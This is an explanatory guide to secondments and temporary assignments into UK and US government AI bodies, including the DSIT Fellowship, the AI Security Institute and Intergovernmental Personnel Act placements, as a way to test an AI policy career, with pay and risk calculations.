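# Secondments into government AI bodies as a trial of a policy career

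## What a secondment is and why people use one to try policy work

A secondment is a temporary assignment to another organisation during which a person stays employed by their own. Governments use secondments to borrow expertise that their staff lack, and they now want people who understand artificial intelligence. A machine-learning researcher might spend a year with a team of officials who write AI policy, then go back to her university. She is the secondee, the university is her home employer and the officials' department is her host. Secondments appeal to people in universities and companies who are considering a career in AI policy because they can find out what government is like before they resign.

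A secondment is "the temporary assignment of an employee from one organisation to another", according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in its brochure for the DSIT Fellowship 2026/27, a part-time, 12-month scheme. The secondee "remains employed by their home organisation" throughout, so applicants must have an employment contract and be on an employer's payroll. Secondees also take on some of an official's duties, because DSIT treats a secondment as a form of recruitment and holds them to the Civil Service Code. Secondments into the UK government typically last from three months to two years, part-time or full-time, according to *Government and academia*, a study of how departments work with researchers by the Institute for Government, a think tank.

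Other arrangements also bring outsiders in for a while, and they differ mainly in what happens to the old job.

| Arrangement | Employer during the placement | Who pays | The old job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Home employer | Home employer, often with repayment from the host | The contract continues |
| Fixed-term appointment | Government | Government | The person normally resigns |
| Unpaid leave | Usually the host | Host or an outside funder | The home employer holds it open on agreed terms |
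| Funded fellowship | Varies by scheme | Often a nonprofit or foundation | The person normally resigns or takes leave |
| Consultancy | The consultant's own firm, or none | Host, through a fee for services | Often no old job to leave |

US agencies can make temporary appointments of up to a year and term appointments of one to four years, according to the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service in *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* (2021). The Horizon Fellowship pays $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year for one or two years of full-time policy work in Washington, according to a notice on a Rutgers University jobs site. Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, which the La Follette School advertised in *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). It can support mid-career professionals through a transition of 3 to 12 months,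 or professors who want to do policy projects alongside research.

A scheme's name is a poor guide to its employment terms. DSIT's "fellowship" is a secondment, and DSIT will not run it as a consultancy contract. Horizon's "fellowship" is a funded full-time placement. The Innovation Fellowship at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, takes AI engineers on a "short term/secondment basis" for 6 to 12 months, according to Imperial College London's *Secondment Opportunities in No10 Downing Street for Research Staff*. Applicants need to ask who will employ them when the placement starts and after it ends.

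### The government bodies

DSIT ran UK science and technology policy, including AI, until July 2026, when the prime minister announced that other departments would take over its functions. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, takes responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector. A new AI Taskforce, in an office that serves the prime minister and cabinet, drives the overall strategy. The business department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, supports science and new industries.

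The Cabinet Office also takes over the AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce its risks. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. According to the AI Safety Institute's job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, it has around 250 staff, and researchers who would typically work at leading AI companies work there alongside experienced civil servants.

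In the US, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on AI and other technology. The Office of Management and Budget shapes how federal agencies buy and use AI, and the National Security Council coordinates security policy across them. Within the Department of Commerce, the National Institute of Standards and Technology produces technical standards and benchmarks for AI systems, and the Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on AI chips. Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). The act does not cover private companies, so an engineer at an AI company usually needs a different route.

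### What the career guides advise

The case for a trial comes mostly from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact. In its 2023 review of AI governance careers, it advised readers to look for tests of fit that take relatively little commitment, such as a policy internship, a fellowship, a short piece of independent research, a course, or just a conversation with someone who does the job. It reasoned that fit is hard to predict because "government work" covers very different jobs and a good deal depends on luck, such as which colleagues a newcomer ends up with. Some people 80,000 Hours had advised went into policy, burned out and moved on.

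Later guides from 80,000 Hours repeat the advice. *Technical governance*, on policy work that needs technical skills, urges readers to try highly technical work, a policy internship and a job in industry. *AI policy in the US government* lists fellowships among the best ways into that work. For the UK, *Policy-oriented government jobs* suggests talking to civil servants and doing an internship. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Two cheap ways to test your fit for policy work*, describes tests that can be done in a weekend.

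None of this amounts to a recommendation of secondments. The 2023 review comes closest. It includes "temporary placements" in a list of ways to test fit, and it notes that governments sometimes bring in academics for "limited stints" as advisers, which may or may not lead to a longer career. The two recent guides on US government and technical governance steer readers to fellowships and internships instead. (80,000 Hours also refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free site from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more detail on US routes.)

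The pages that do promote secondments by name come from the government, which wants the secondees. Civil Service Careers' *Working with government* invites scientists and engineers to join "through a permanent role, a secondment, fellowship, or advisory board". Its *Civil Service Secondments* page advertises wider networks and career development, and the official guide *Routes for academic engagement with government* points academics, companies and charities to DSIT's programme. DSIT tells home employers that their employee will come back with new skills. The idea of a secondment as a trial therefore combines advice about testing fit with advice from a different source about lending expertise.

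A secondment can still reasonably be treated as a way to test a policy career. Many of the low-commitment tests in the guides suit students. The internships in the UK guide are for undergraduates and recent graduates, and a 40-year-old research manager can hardly take one. A secondment gives her something similar at her own level of seniority. However, a year in a department is a much bigger commitment than the guides' tests. In the 2023 review, 80,000 Hours suggested stopping a self-directed research project after a month or so without funding or encouraging feedback.

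### The drawbacks a trial can and cannot reveal

The guides describe several drawbacks of government work. 80,000 Hours says that US federal roles involve long hours, low job security and high turnover, and that staff often have to rebuild relationships and adjust to new bosses. Many roles depend on which party holds power. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) adds that legislative jobs often mean frantic days, and that White House jobs can be even more demanding. The 2023 review mentions slow progress and the long wait for any real authority. Pay is lower than in industry, and the gap widens with seniority in technical governance.

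In the UK, by contrast, civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, and 80,000 Hours put their usual week at about 40 hours. The people interviewed for its guide complained more about a conformist, hierarchical culture and about how hard it is to see their impact. The guide dates from 2017, with later updates, so its salary figures may be too old to rely on.

A secondment lets a person try the hours, culture and slow pace of policy work while her home employer keeps her under contract and pays her salary. She can therefore enjoy the year and take a permanent post without having experienced the pay or the job insecurity, which are two of the main drawbacks.

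### What "low-risk" could mean

Income is the risk that a secondment handles best. On the UK scheme for digital specialists, the home employer keeps paying the secondee's usual salary and benefits, and the government offers to repay it, according to Civil Service Careers' *DDaT Digital Secondment Programme*. DSIT repays home employers only up to the equivalent civil service pay band, so the employer covers the difference if the secondee earns more.

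Secondees' old jobs are safer than if they had resigned, but a continuing contract does not by itself keep a particular post open, because employers reorganise and projects end. Secondees therefore want a right to return, meaning a written assurance that they can go back to their old job or a comparable one. This matters most to people from companies, since 80,000 Hours reports that many people believe it is easier to move from the private sector into the civil service than to move back.

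A secondment can slow a person's progress in their original career, whatever the contract says. A researcher who spends a year on briefings publishes less and may miss a grant round, and an engineer may miss a promotion. The loss is probably worse in AI than in most fields because methods go out of date so quickly. A part-time secondment reduces the loss if the home employer cuts the person's regular workload to match.

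A secondment does little for reputation and may harm it. Working for one administration can count against a person under the next. 80,000 Hours warns that any past association with a party, including donations, effectively locks people into that party for many US roles. People may also suspect that a secondee's outside employer or funder is buying influence. Ben Buchanan, who took leave from a Georgetown professorship to work on AI in the Biden White House, faced press criticism of this kind. He told the Washington Examiner, for its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff.

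A secondee may also spend the year with little influence. People who spoke to the Institute for Government blamed failed secondments on staff turnover in the host team, poor induction, managers with no time for the secondee, and mismatched expectations. The institute found these problems more common in one-off secondments than in organised schemes. Even in a good scheme, the host department can be reorganised. A 2026 job advertisement, DSIT's *AI Industry Opportunities Senior Advisor*, warns candidates that the role will end up in one of the new departments. Permanent officials also complain of having little influence, but they have more time to outlast a bad team. A secondee with six months left may conclude that policy work does not suit her because of problems specific to her placement.

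Calling a secondment "low-risk" is therefore fair for someone who worries about salary and having a job to return to, but much less convincing for someone who worries about a stalled research programme or a wasted year.

### When a secondment beats resigning

A small calculation shows how these risks trade off. The numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units that lump together money, time and career standing.

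Let p be the chance that policy work suits the person. If it does not suit her, she loses L if she resigned to do it, or a smaller amount, l, if she tried it on a secondment. If it does suit her, resigning counts as zero loss, but on a secondment she loses d, through delay or through a weaker role than a permanent recruit would have had.

The expected loss from resigning is (1−p)L. The expected loss from a secondment is (1−p)l + p·d. The secondment is better when the second sum is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

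(1−p)(L−l) > p·d

Suppose L is 60, l is 10 and d is 20. At p = 0.5, resigning has an expected loss of 30 and a secondment 15. At p = 0.8, resigning has the lower expected loss, at 12 compared with 18 for a secondment. The two are equal at p = 50/70, or about 0.71. On these numbers, someone more confident than that should resign, even though a secondment would still rule out the worst outcome.

The threshold depends a good deal on the inputs. If d doubles to 40, perhaps because a permanent post is open now and will not be open next year, the threshold drops to about 0.56. If L is only 30, because her old employer would gladly rehire her, it drops to 0.5. A person who can easily return to her old job has less need of a secondment, but a generous employer is also the kind most likely to agree to one.

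The calculation assumes that the trial reveals whether the work suits her and that a permanent job can follow if it does. Either assumption can fail. DSIT offers its fellows the chance to "explore opportunities for further involvement in policy-related work", which is not a job offer. Let e be the chance that a suited person goes home anyway, either because a bad placement misled her or because no post came up, and suppose that this adds 100 to her loss. At p = 0.5, the expected loss from a secondment rises from 15 to 15 + 50e. Once e reaches 0.3, the secondment is no better than resigning.

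## Secondments to the UK science department and the AI Security Institute

The DSIT Fellowship is the most organised way for an outsider to try AI policy work in the UK government while keeping another job. It follows a pilot of DSIT's Expert Exchange Programme and an earlier Science and Technology Fellowship (DSIT, 2025). DSIT recruited a fourth cohort in spring 2026 for placements due to start that autumn. The scheme's future is uncertain because the government decided in July to abolish the department, but its terms are still the best guide to what a UK secondment involves for a secondee and their home employer.

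### Getting a place on the DSIT Fellowship

Because the fellowship is a secondment, DSIT turned away consultants who own their companies and pay themselves in dividends. People who already worked part-time and foreign nationals with a UK employer and the right to work in the country could apply.

The affiliation rule narrowed the field much more. Applicants needed a direct tie, for example as a fellow or award-holder, to one of nine partner bodies. These included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. DSIT wanted mid- to late-career experts, although a few host teams said career stage did not matter. The obvious route for people in industry was techUK, but its *DSIT opportunities* page still described the closed 2025 round after the 2026 round had opened, so anyone who relied on it could have missed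 the deadline.

DSIT listed 33 placements, eight of them on AI, and let people apply for as many as they liked. Each applicant sent a CV and a statement of suitability of up to 300 words by 6 May 2026. Host teams then held a "matching conversation" with the applicants who interested them. DSIT told applicants that they did not need to prepare, but in its 2025 guidance it called the same conversation an interview, and applicants would be wise to treat it as one. It is also their best chance to find out who would manage them and what the team expects. DSIT expected fellows and hosts to design the work together, with the advertised placement as a starting point.

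DSIT chose the final cohort based on these conversations and the balance of the group. Successful applicants then went through the government's baseline security check and a social media check, according to DSIT's privacy notice. DSIT also passed each applicant's name to the partner body concerned. The process takes months. Keri Wong, a fellow from University College London, started her project in November 2025, five months after applications closed for that year's cohort.

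DSIT does not let fellows do the 12-month placement full-time. Fellows in the third cohort worked two to three days a week, and DSIT expected the fourth cohort to spend some of their time in the office. Allowing for holidays, a fellow working two days a week does roughly 90 days of government work over the year. That is enough to learn how a team operates, but colleagues will handle many urgent requests on days when the fellow is away.

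DSIT also offered an induction event, quarterly training days and a contact outside the fellow's line management. The Institute for Government heard that poor induction and overstretched managers were common reasons for secondments to fail, so these are sensible precautions. The outside contact could especially help a fellow whose placement is going badly because of their manager.

### The Frontier AI Fellow and other placements

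The placement closest to AI safety was the Frontier AI Fellow at the Government Office for Science, which gives scientific advice to the prime minister and cabinet. The fellow would help the office and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser work out where AI capabilities are heading and what that means for policy. The fellow would also advise on how the public sector and the wider economy could deploy AI safely, help colleagues who want to use AI in their analysis and briefings, and support the office's contribution to cross-government work on AI risks led by AISI.

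This is advisory work, so a fellow who enjoys it will learn that she likes explaining technical trends to officials, but she may still not know whether she would like negotiating a policy between departments or taking a bill through Parliament. The AI Innovation and Regulatory Reform Fellow would have seen more of that kind of work, because the team was developing the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products that current regulation hinders, and was preparing legislation for it. Other AI placements covered copyright, the labour market, scientific research and public computing infrastructure. People who want to test a policy career should choose a placement by the kind of work as well as the subject.

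### Who pays for the fellow's time

DSIT advertised the fellowship to employers as "zero-cost professional development", but it caps what it repays by pay band, so employers recover the full salary only if the secondee earns no more than the cap.

Suppose a secondee earns £100,000, the equivalent pay band stops at £70,000, and she works at DSIT two days a week. Those days are 40% of her working week, so they cost her employer £40,000 over the year. DSIT repays 40% of £70,000, or £28,000, and the employer covers the remaining £12,000. These figures are illustrative and leave out pension and national insurance contributions. The table applies the same cap to other salaries.

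| Secondee's salary | Employer's shortfall, two days a week | Employer's shortfall, three days a week |
|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | None | None |
| £100,000 | £12,000 | £18,000 |
| £150,000 | £32,000 | £48,000 |

Because of the cap, a senior engineer at an AI company may have to persuade her employer to pay tens of thousands of pounds towards her secondment. Many academics earn too little for the cap to matter, but if a university accepts DSIT's money without reassigning any teaching, the academic does two days a week of government work on top of a full-time job. She should get the reduction in her workload in writing, along with her right to return.

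Two other schemes suit people who would rather build software than advise on policy. The Open Source AI Fellowship was a pilot by Meta, DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Fellows spent 12 months in a DSIT team building open-source tools for government, such as AI assistants that process sensitive documents entirely on government systems. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* offered to reimburse salaries of up to £85,000 a year. Applicants needed an employment contract that ran beyond the end of the fellowship. This gives secondees some assurance of a job afterwards, but excludes researchers whose contracts end sooner.

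The Innovation Fellowship at 10 Downing Street has a faster application process and is simpler to fund. The government covers the whole cost, and applicants can go from a first phone call to an interview in three weeks, according to Imperial College London.

### How AISI hires

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits mainly through job advertisements, and its pay is far above ordinary civil service rates. In its *Expression of Interest* for researchers working on controlling future AI agents, most salaries are between £65,000 and £145,000, including a base salary and a technical allowance. At the middle of AISI's five levels, a researcher earns £105,000 to £115,000, of which £61,620 is base salary. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base, about £17,900, into a pension.

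AISI does take secondees. It notes in the same advertisement that staff benefits may differ for people who join through "other employment arrangements such as secondments". It does not specify who qualifies for a secondment or who pays, so a candidate who wants to keep her job should ask the recruitment team before she applies, and should also ask whether a secondee can receive the technical allowance. An academic who earns £60,000 and stays on her university's terms could earn at least £45,000 a year less than a colleague whom AISI employs directly. In that case, a secondment would be safer than resigning but pay much less, and unpaid leave from the university may be better than either.

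The usual alternative to a secondment is a fixed-term appointment, which AISI can make quickly because of an arrangement with the Civil Service Commission, the regulator of civil service recruitment. Departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Commission can make an exception if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment initiative. Departments use these exceptions to bring in specialists for a fixed period.

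The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* describes how the Commission came to pilot "class approvals" for AISI. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the specialists it wanted were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. DSIT argued that AISI had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. Under the pilot, AISI could hire a small number of people for defined types of role if it followed agreed steps, including technical and behavioural interviews. After AISI improved its reporting, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance of exceptions. The Commission monitors how AISI uses these exceptions and publishes those it approves for senior posts. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

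Fast hiring is good for AISI and for candidates who are ready to leave their jobs. It is less helpful to an academic who wants to keep hers, since a university may take much longer than a week to agree to a secondment or leave. People who join under an exception also have no guarantee of a permanent post, and would probably have to win an open competition to get one.

A year at AISI may harm a research career less than a year in a policy team, because AISI gives its researchers large amounts of computing power, early access to new models and opportunities to publish. But these research conditions also make a technical job there a weak test of policy work, since a researcher can enjoy a year of running experiments and learn little about whether she would like being a policy official.

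### Academics who combined both jobs

Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth is the clearest public example of an academic who worked at AISI while keeping a university post. She joined DSIT part-time as an AI risk analyst in the Central AI Risk Function. DSIT then moved her to AISI, at that time called the AI Safety Institute, in an internal restructuring. She therefore arrived through the department's secondment programme rather than AISI's own hiring process.

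Academics have also had a route through research grants. AISI was a partner in a 2024–25 fellowship scheme, along with DSIT's AI policy directorate, the culture department and the communications regulator Ofcom, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Route B Digital Society 24 25 Scheme Guidance Notes*. The host bodies helped define each project, and DSIT and a public research council funded the scheme. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* page lists the fellows and their universities by host body. One award, to a fellow from the University for the Creative Arts who partnered with the culture department, was worth about £64,000. An academic who wins such a grant already has funding when she approaches her university, which is easier than asking it to cover a shortfall.

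Jade Leung has also combined government and academic work, but she started in government. She was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her case shows that AISI will let its leaders hold an outside academic post, but a newcomer may not be able to negotiate the same terms.

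### What former fellows report

DSIT included accounts by Khan and two other fellows in its brochure for the fourth cohort. Khan developed methods to quantify the harms of AI and led several projects with outside consultants, including one on how to record the risks of autonomous robots. She found government "fast paced" compared with academia, where "everything is steady and slow". Her account is consistent with the career guides' warnings about slow progress in government, since officials often work to short deadlines on policies that take years to come into force.

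Andy Harrison came from QinetiQ, a defence technology company, after three decades working on data and AI. He joined the data protection policy team and used his experience to help officials understand how companies deploy AI. Wong worked on a study of the future of childhood and adolescence at the Government Office for Science. She most enjoyed having to switch tasks and respond promptly to new policy questions about social media, and liked having "one foot in academia and one in government". Alex Casson, a biomedical engineer at the University of Manchester, called his fellowship "a hands-on experience, not a spectator role" in Government Transformation's *Government seeks top tech talent to drive AI reform*.

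All four accounts come from publicity for the scheme, and DSIT had no reason to include a fellow who had a bad year. They are useful as evidence that fellows do real tasks, that the subjects can change at short notice, and that a restructuring can move a fellow to a different organisation. Readers cannot tell from them how many placements fail, and none of them mentions pay, workload at the home employer or plans to stay in government.

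DSIT said in a 2025 press release that fellows in earlier cohorts had shaped major government strategies and "returned to their organisations with powerful new insights", so it counts returning as a success. Someone who hopes to move into policy would want to know how many fellows stayed, but there appears to be no public figure for this and no independent evaluation of the scheme. The chance that a fellow who likes the work will go back to their organisation anyway had a large effect on the calculation in the previous section, and nobody can estimate it with any confidence without this data.

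DSIT publishes the names and main affiliations of fellows who consent. With only 25 places in the third cohort, an applicant could contact several former fellows and ask what happened after the year ended, whether their employers reduced their workload, and whether anyone in the cohort left early.

### The break-up of DSIT

The government announced the break-up of DSIT on 22 July 2026, after applications for the fourth cohort had closed and before the placements were due to start. The fellowship covers work that will be split between departments. AI strategy goes to the Cabinet Office and science to the business department, so an AI for Science Fellow could plausibly belong to either. Online safety and the Government Digital Service go to an expanded culture department. The Cabinet Office's summary of the changes does not mention the Government Office for Science, which hosts the Frontier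 AI Fellow.

Two weeks later, it was still unclear where DSIT's teams would go. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that the distribution reported in the media "remains unconfirmed" by ministers. Her committee scheduled a hearing on the abolition for 15 September. There appears to be no public statement on whether the fourth cohort started in the autumn as planned.

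AISI's destination was clearer, because the government announced its move to the Cabinet Office at the outset. The transfer itself seems to have taken longer, as AISI still described itself on its website as part of DSIT in October. At the Cabinet Office, it joins the AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026) and the senior official Ollie Ilott heads (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, which could give its staff and secondees more influence. It could also make their work more sensitive to a change of prime minister, and a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered this reorganisation.

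A reorganisation like this is less risky for a secondee than for someone who has resigned from her job, because the secondee's contract with her home employer continues whatever happens to the host. Khan's move to AISI suggests that a reorganisation can even improve a placement. But a secondee who has already handed over her teaching or projects can lose months while officials decide where her team belongs. Before she hands over that work, she and her employer should get written confirmation of which department will host her, who will manage her and whose budget will reimburse her salary.

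## Assignments to US agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Academics and nonprofit staff in the US can try government work through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). This route is much older than the DSIT Fellowship and much less organised, with no annual intake or central list of placements. Each assignment depends on a separate agreement between a federal agency and the person's employer. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gives the general terms on its guidance page, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

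### Who can take an assignment

Staff of universities, federally funded research centres, and state, local and tribal governments are eligible. Staff of other organisations, mostly nonprofits, are eligible once a federal agency has certified their employer. Certification is permanent and other agencies can accept it, so a researcher at an AI policy nonprofit will face less paperwork if a colleague has already done an assignment.

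The assignee must have worked for her home employer for at least 90 days in a career position. OPM excludes students who work as research, graduate or teaching assistants or in "similar temporary positions". A doctoral student in machine learning cannot use the IPA, and a postdoctoral researcher on a short contract would need to ask the agency whether her post counts.

An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the assignee must return to her regular employer for at least 12 months before taking another. Assignments can also be part-time or intermittent. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team that tests whether government programmes work, has taken people for as little as 5% of their time, according to its *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Toolkit* (2024). That is about two hours a week, which is too little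 to show anyone what an official's job is like.

The agency and the home employer negotiate how to split the cost of an assignment. The agency can pay all, some or none of it, and OPM suggests that the organisation that benefits most should pay the larger share. Agreements in which the agency pays nothing are very rare, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and has long relied on assignees, asks home employers to contribute at least 10% for a full-time assignment. That is $20,000 a year on a $200,000 salary and benefits package, and a university also has to find someone to teach the assignee's courses. An agency with less money may ask for much more. In one of the guidebook's examples, an agency has only $75,000 to put towards a $200,000 package and asks the home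 employer to pay the remaining $125,000.

A professor who has to stop consulting for AI companies during the assignment may be able to make up some of the lost income, because OPM lets agencies count income from certain job-related consulting as part of her academic pay.

### Getting an agency to agree

A candidate usually has to find a federal manager who wants her. OPM tells agencies that management should initiate assignments and that the benefits to the two organisations come before "the desires or personal needs of an individual employee". Agencies do not post assignments on USAJobs, the federal jobs site, but find people mainly through personal networks, direct approaches and sometimes LinkedIn. Someone who wants to test a policy career should therefore pitch a problem she can help the agency solve and play down her own curiosity about government.

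Once a manager is interested, the agreement goes through the agency's human resources, finance and ethics offices in turn. The Partnership for Public Service found that this took three to six months on average. It advises academics to plan teaching cover for several semesters before and after the proposed dates, which is sensible because the start date can easily slip.

### Detail or appointment

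An assignment is either a detail, in which the assignee keeps her home employer's terms of employment, or an appointment, in which she becomes a federal employee for the length of the assignment. Details are much more common. Purdue University's *Guidance for Establishing Intergovernmental Personnel Act Agreements* (2024), written for its own staff, describes appointments as rare. The table is based on OPM's guidance.

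| | Detail | Appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Home salary, with a top-up if it is below the minimum for an established federal post | Federal salary, normally from the bottom of the grade |
| Health cover | Home employer's plan; no access to the federal scheme | Federal scheme only if the appointment ends the home cover |
| Federal pension | No | No |
| Leave | Home employer's rules | Federal rules |

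Suppose the minimum salary for a federal post is $120,000. A researcher who earns $90,000 at a nonprofit would receive a $30,000 top-up on a detail. A professor who earns $180,000 would keep her salary on a detail, but on an appointment her pay could fall to $120,000 unless the agency offers a higher step or her university makes up the difference.

Pensions are a particular risk for appointees. OPM says they cannot join federal retirement plans. The Partnership for Public Service says they can, but OPM is the better authority on its own programme. A professor who accepts an appointment without checking whether her university will keep contributing could lose up to four years of pension contributions. A detail avoids most of these problems and is the better choice for a trial unless the post requires an appointment.

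### How well the rules protect the old job

OPM advises that the agreement should let the assignee return to her old position or to one of "comparable pay, duties and seniority". This is stronger protection than the DSIT Fellowship offers, where the secondee has to ask for such a promise. She should still read the agreement, because OPM leaves the drafting to the agency and the home employer. If grants pay her salary, she should ask who will fund the post when she comes back.

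The placement is much less secure. Either organisation can end it at any time, and OPM asks for 30 days' notice only "where possible". It must also end immediately if the assignee stops working for her original employer, even if she is on an appointment and the government pays her. If her university closed her department and she lost her job, she would therefore lose her federal work too. An assignee on detail is not protected either, because the home employer's personnel decisions still apply to her. Changing employers part-way through is also difficult, because she would need a new agreement and 90 days in the new job.

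An assignee who accepts relocation expenses must pay them back if she leaves before completing a year or the whole assignment, whichever is shorter. OPM makes an exception for reasons beyond her control, and agencies can waive the debt, but finding out that she dislikes policy work would probably not qualify. Someone who is unsure about government could avoid this risk by choosing a part-time or remote assignment, if the agency allows one, or by paying for her own move.

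A detail with a written right to return is therefore low-risk for her income and her old job, but not for the placement itself.

### Moving into a permanent federal job

OPM says that the programme "is not to be used as a mechanism to facilitate career changes" and that agencies should not offer assignees permanent appointments. Someone who uses an assignment as a trial can still learn whether she likes the work, but the agency should not simply keep her on, even after seeing her do it for two years. In the earlier calculation, this raises the chance that a person suited to the work returns to her old employer anyway, which was the main weakness of a secondment.

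The rule does not require an outside assignee to return to her employer permanently. The Partnership for Public Service tells assignees that they must return, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says that the employee "can return", and it requires a period of service afterwards only from federal staff assigned to outside organizations. An outside assignee can apply for a federal vacancy like anyone else and resign from her old job if she gets it, subject to whatever she has promised her employer. She would normally have to compete for a permanent civil service post, because agencies choose assignees without competition, but her contacts and knowledge of the agency should help.

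Salin Geevarghese, profiled in the Partnership for Public Service guidebook, is a rare documented example of someone who stayed. He worked for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a charity for children and families, before he joined the housing department on an IPA assignment early in the Obama administration. He helped set up a new office there, then became a senior political appointee and eventually a deputy assistant secretary, and spent more than seven years in the administration. However, political appointees normally leave when the president does, so he did not move into a permanent civil service career. There seem to be no published statistics on how many assignees later take federal jobs, and his case is little evidence of how likely that is.

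### What assignees do

The kind of assignment determines what a person can learn from it. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Governing by Assignment*, sort assignments into four uses:

- **Localism:** federal staff go to state, local or tribal governments to build up expertise there. This was the original purpose, and it has largely disappeared.
- **Staffing:** academics and nonprofit staff fill ordinary posts at agencies that need their expertise.
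- **Leadership:** outsiders take senior posts in a presidential administration, sometimes while it waits for the Senate to confirm a nominee.
- **Projects:** academics carry out a defined piece of research or evaluation, often part-time.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main example of an agency staffed partly by assignees under the Act, who made up 12.3% of its full-time equivalent staff in 2022. NSF calls them "rotators". They recommend which research proposals to fund and help set priorities for their fields. This work can show an AI researcher that she likes funding research, but she may still know little about writing regulation or advising cabinet secretaries.

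An assignment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is a better test of policy work because the office advises the president. In response to a freedom of information request, the office listed 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, 18 of them from organisations other than universities. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, it had only four IPA assignees. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2020 figure is a snapshot and the later one covers 19 months, but opportunities still seem to depend a good deal on who is president.

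Some assignees hold senior AI posts, although a mid-career researcher is unlikely to get one. Lynne Parker was on an IPA assignment while she was national AI director and a deputy chief technology officer at the White House. She published recommendations on AI research and contributed to the national strategy for AI research and development. Cui and colleagues think the Department of Veterans Affairs also used the IPA to bring in its first AI director.

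Project assignments suit people who want to keep up their research, and they are probably the easiest for a university to accept. They are also the weakest trial of a policy career, because a statistician who analyses an agency's data one day a week may never see how officials use her results.

Assignees also get less management experience than they used to. OPM lets them lead projects and assign work, but they cannot review performance, discipline staff or give rewards. NSF ignored these limits for years. In October 2024, its assignees held 27 supervisory posts, including half of the division directorships, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). NSF then moved them out of its senior executive posts (Government Executive, 2025), and career staff replaced them. A professor can no longer use an assignment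 to find out whether she could run a federal division.

### The 2025 cuts

The second Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce severely tested the "low-risk" claim. At NSF, the cuts first hit new permanent staff, so visiting scholars under the IPA were briefly safer than people who had resigned from other jobs to join. NSF fired 168 probationary employees on 18 February 2025 (Bravender, 2025, *Science agency fires 168 employees*). Some had already finished the one-year probation in their contracts, but NSF had reclassified them after OPM demanded a two-year period (American Institute of Physics, 2025, *The Week of Feb 24, 2025*). In a letter of protest to NSF, Congressman Beyer (2025) noted that the agency had renewed the visiting scholars' appointments on 5 February.

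NSF reinstated the probationary staff about two weeks later, after a judge ruled that OPM could not direct other agencies to make layoffs, according to *NSF Reinstating Probationary Employees* (Zhang, 2025). Some reinstated staff at the science agencies lost their jobs again later in the year, and some described the experience as "a complete roller coaster", according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*.

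In May, NSF management told staff in the memo *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) that it planned to cut the temporary workforce, including assignees, from 368 people to about 70, with no extensions beyond current end dates. It planned to keep posts that supported presidential priorities, including AI, and some rotators in leadership roles. Over the year, NSF eliminated three-quarters of its rotator positions, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the journal *Science*. About 92 (45%) of the 204 people with science and engineering doctorates who left NSF were rotators.

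The planned cut to temporary staff was about 81%, whereas NSF as a whole shrank by more than 30%, according to AIP. An assignee was therefore more likely to lose her place than a typical employee, but she had less to lose, since she normally had a university job to go back to and a fired recruit might have had nothing. The cuts support the claim that an assignment is safer than resigning, but they also show how quickly an agency can withdraw a placement or an expected extension.

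They were worse for assignees who had decided to stay in government. NSF suspended all hiring on 20 January 2025 because of a government-wide freeze, which the White House later extended to mid-October. An assignee whose term ended that summer would have had little chance of a permanent post at NSF, however well she had done. According to AIP, by February 2026 the agency had around 1,300 employees, which its chief management officer called "too low", and was seeking permission to hire more.

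The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the nearest US equivalent of the UK's AISI. There seems to be no public account of how the cuts affected the centre or any assignees there.

### Effects on careers and universities

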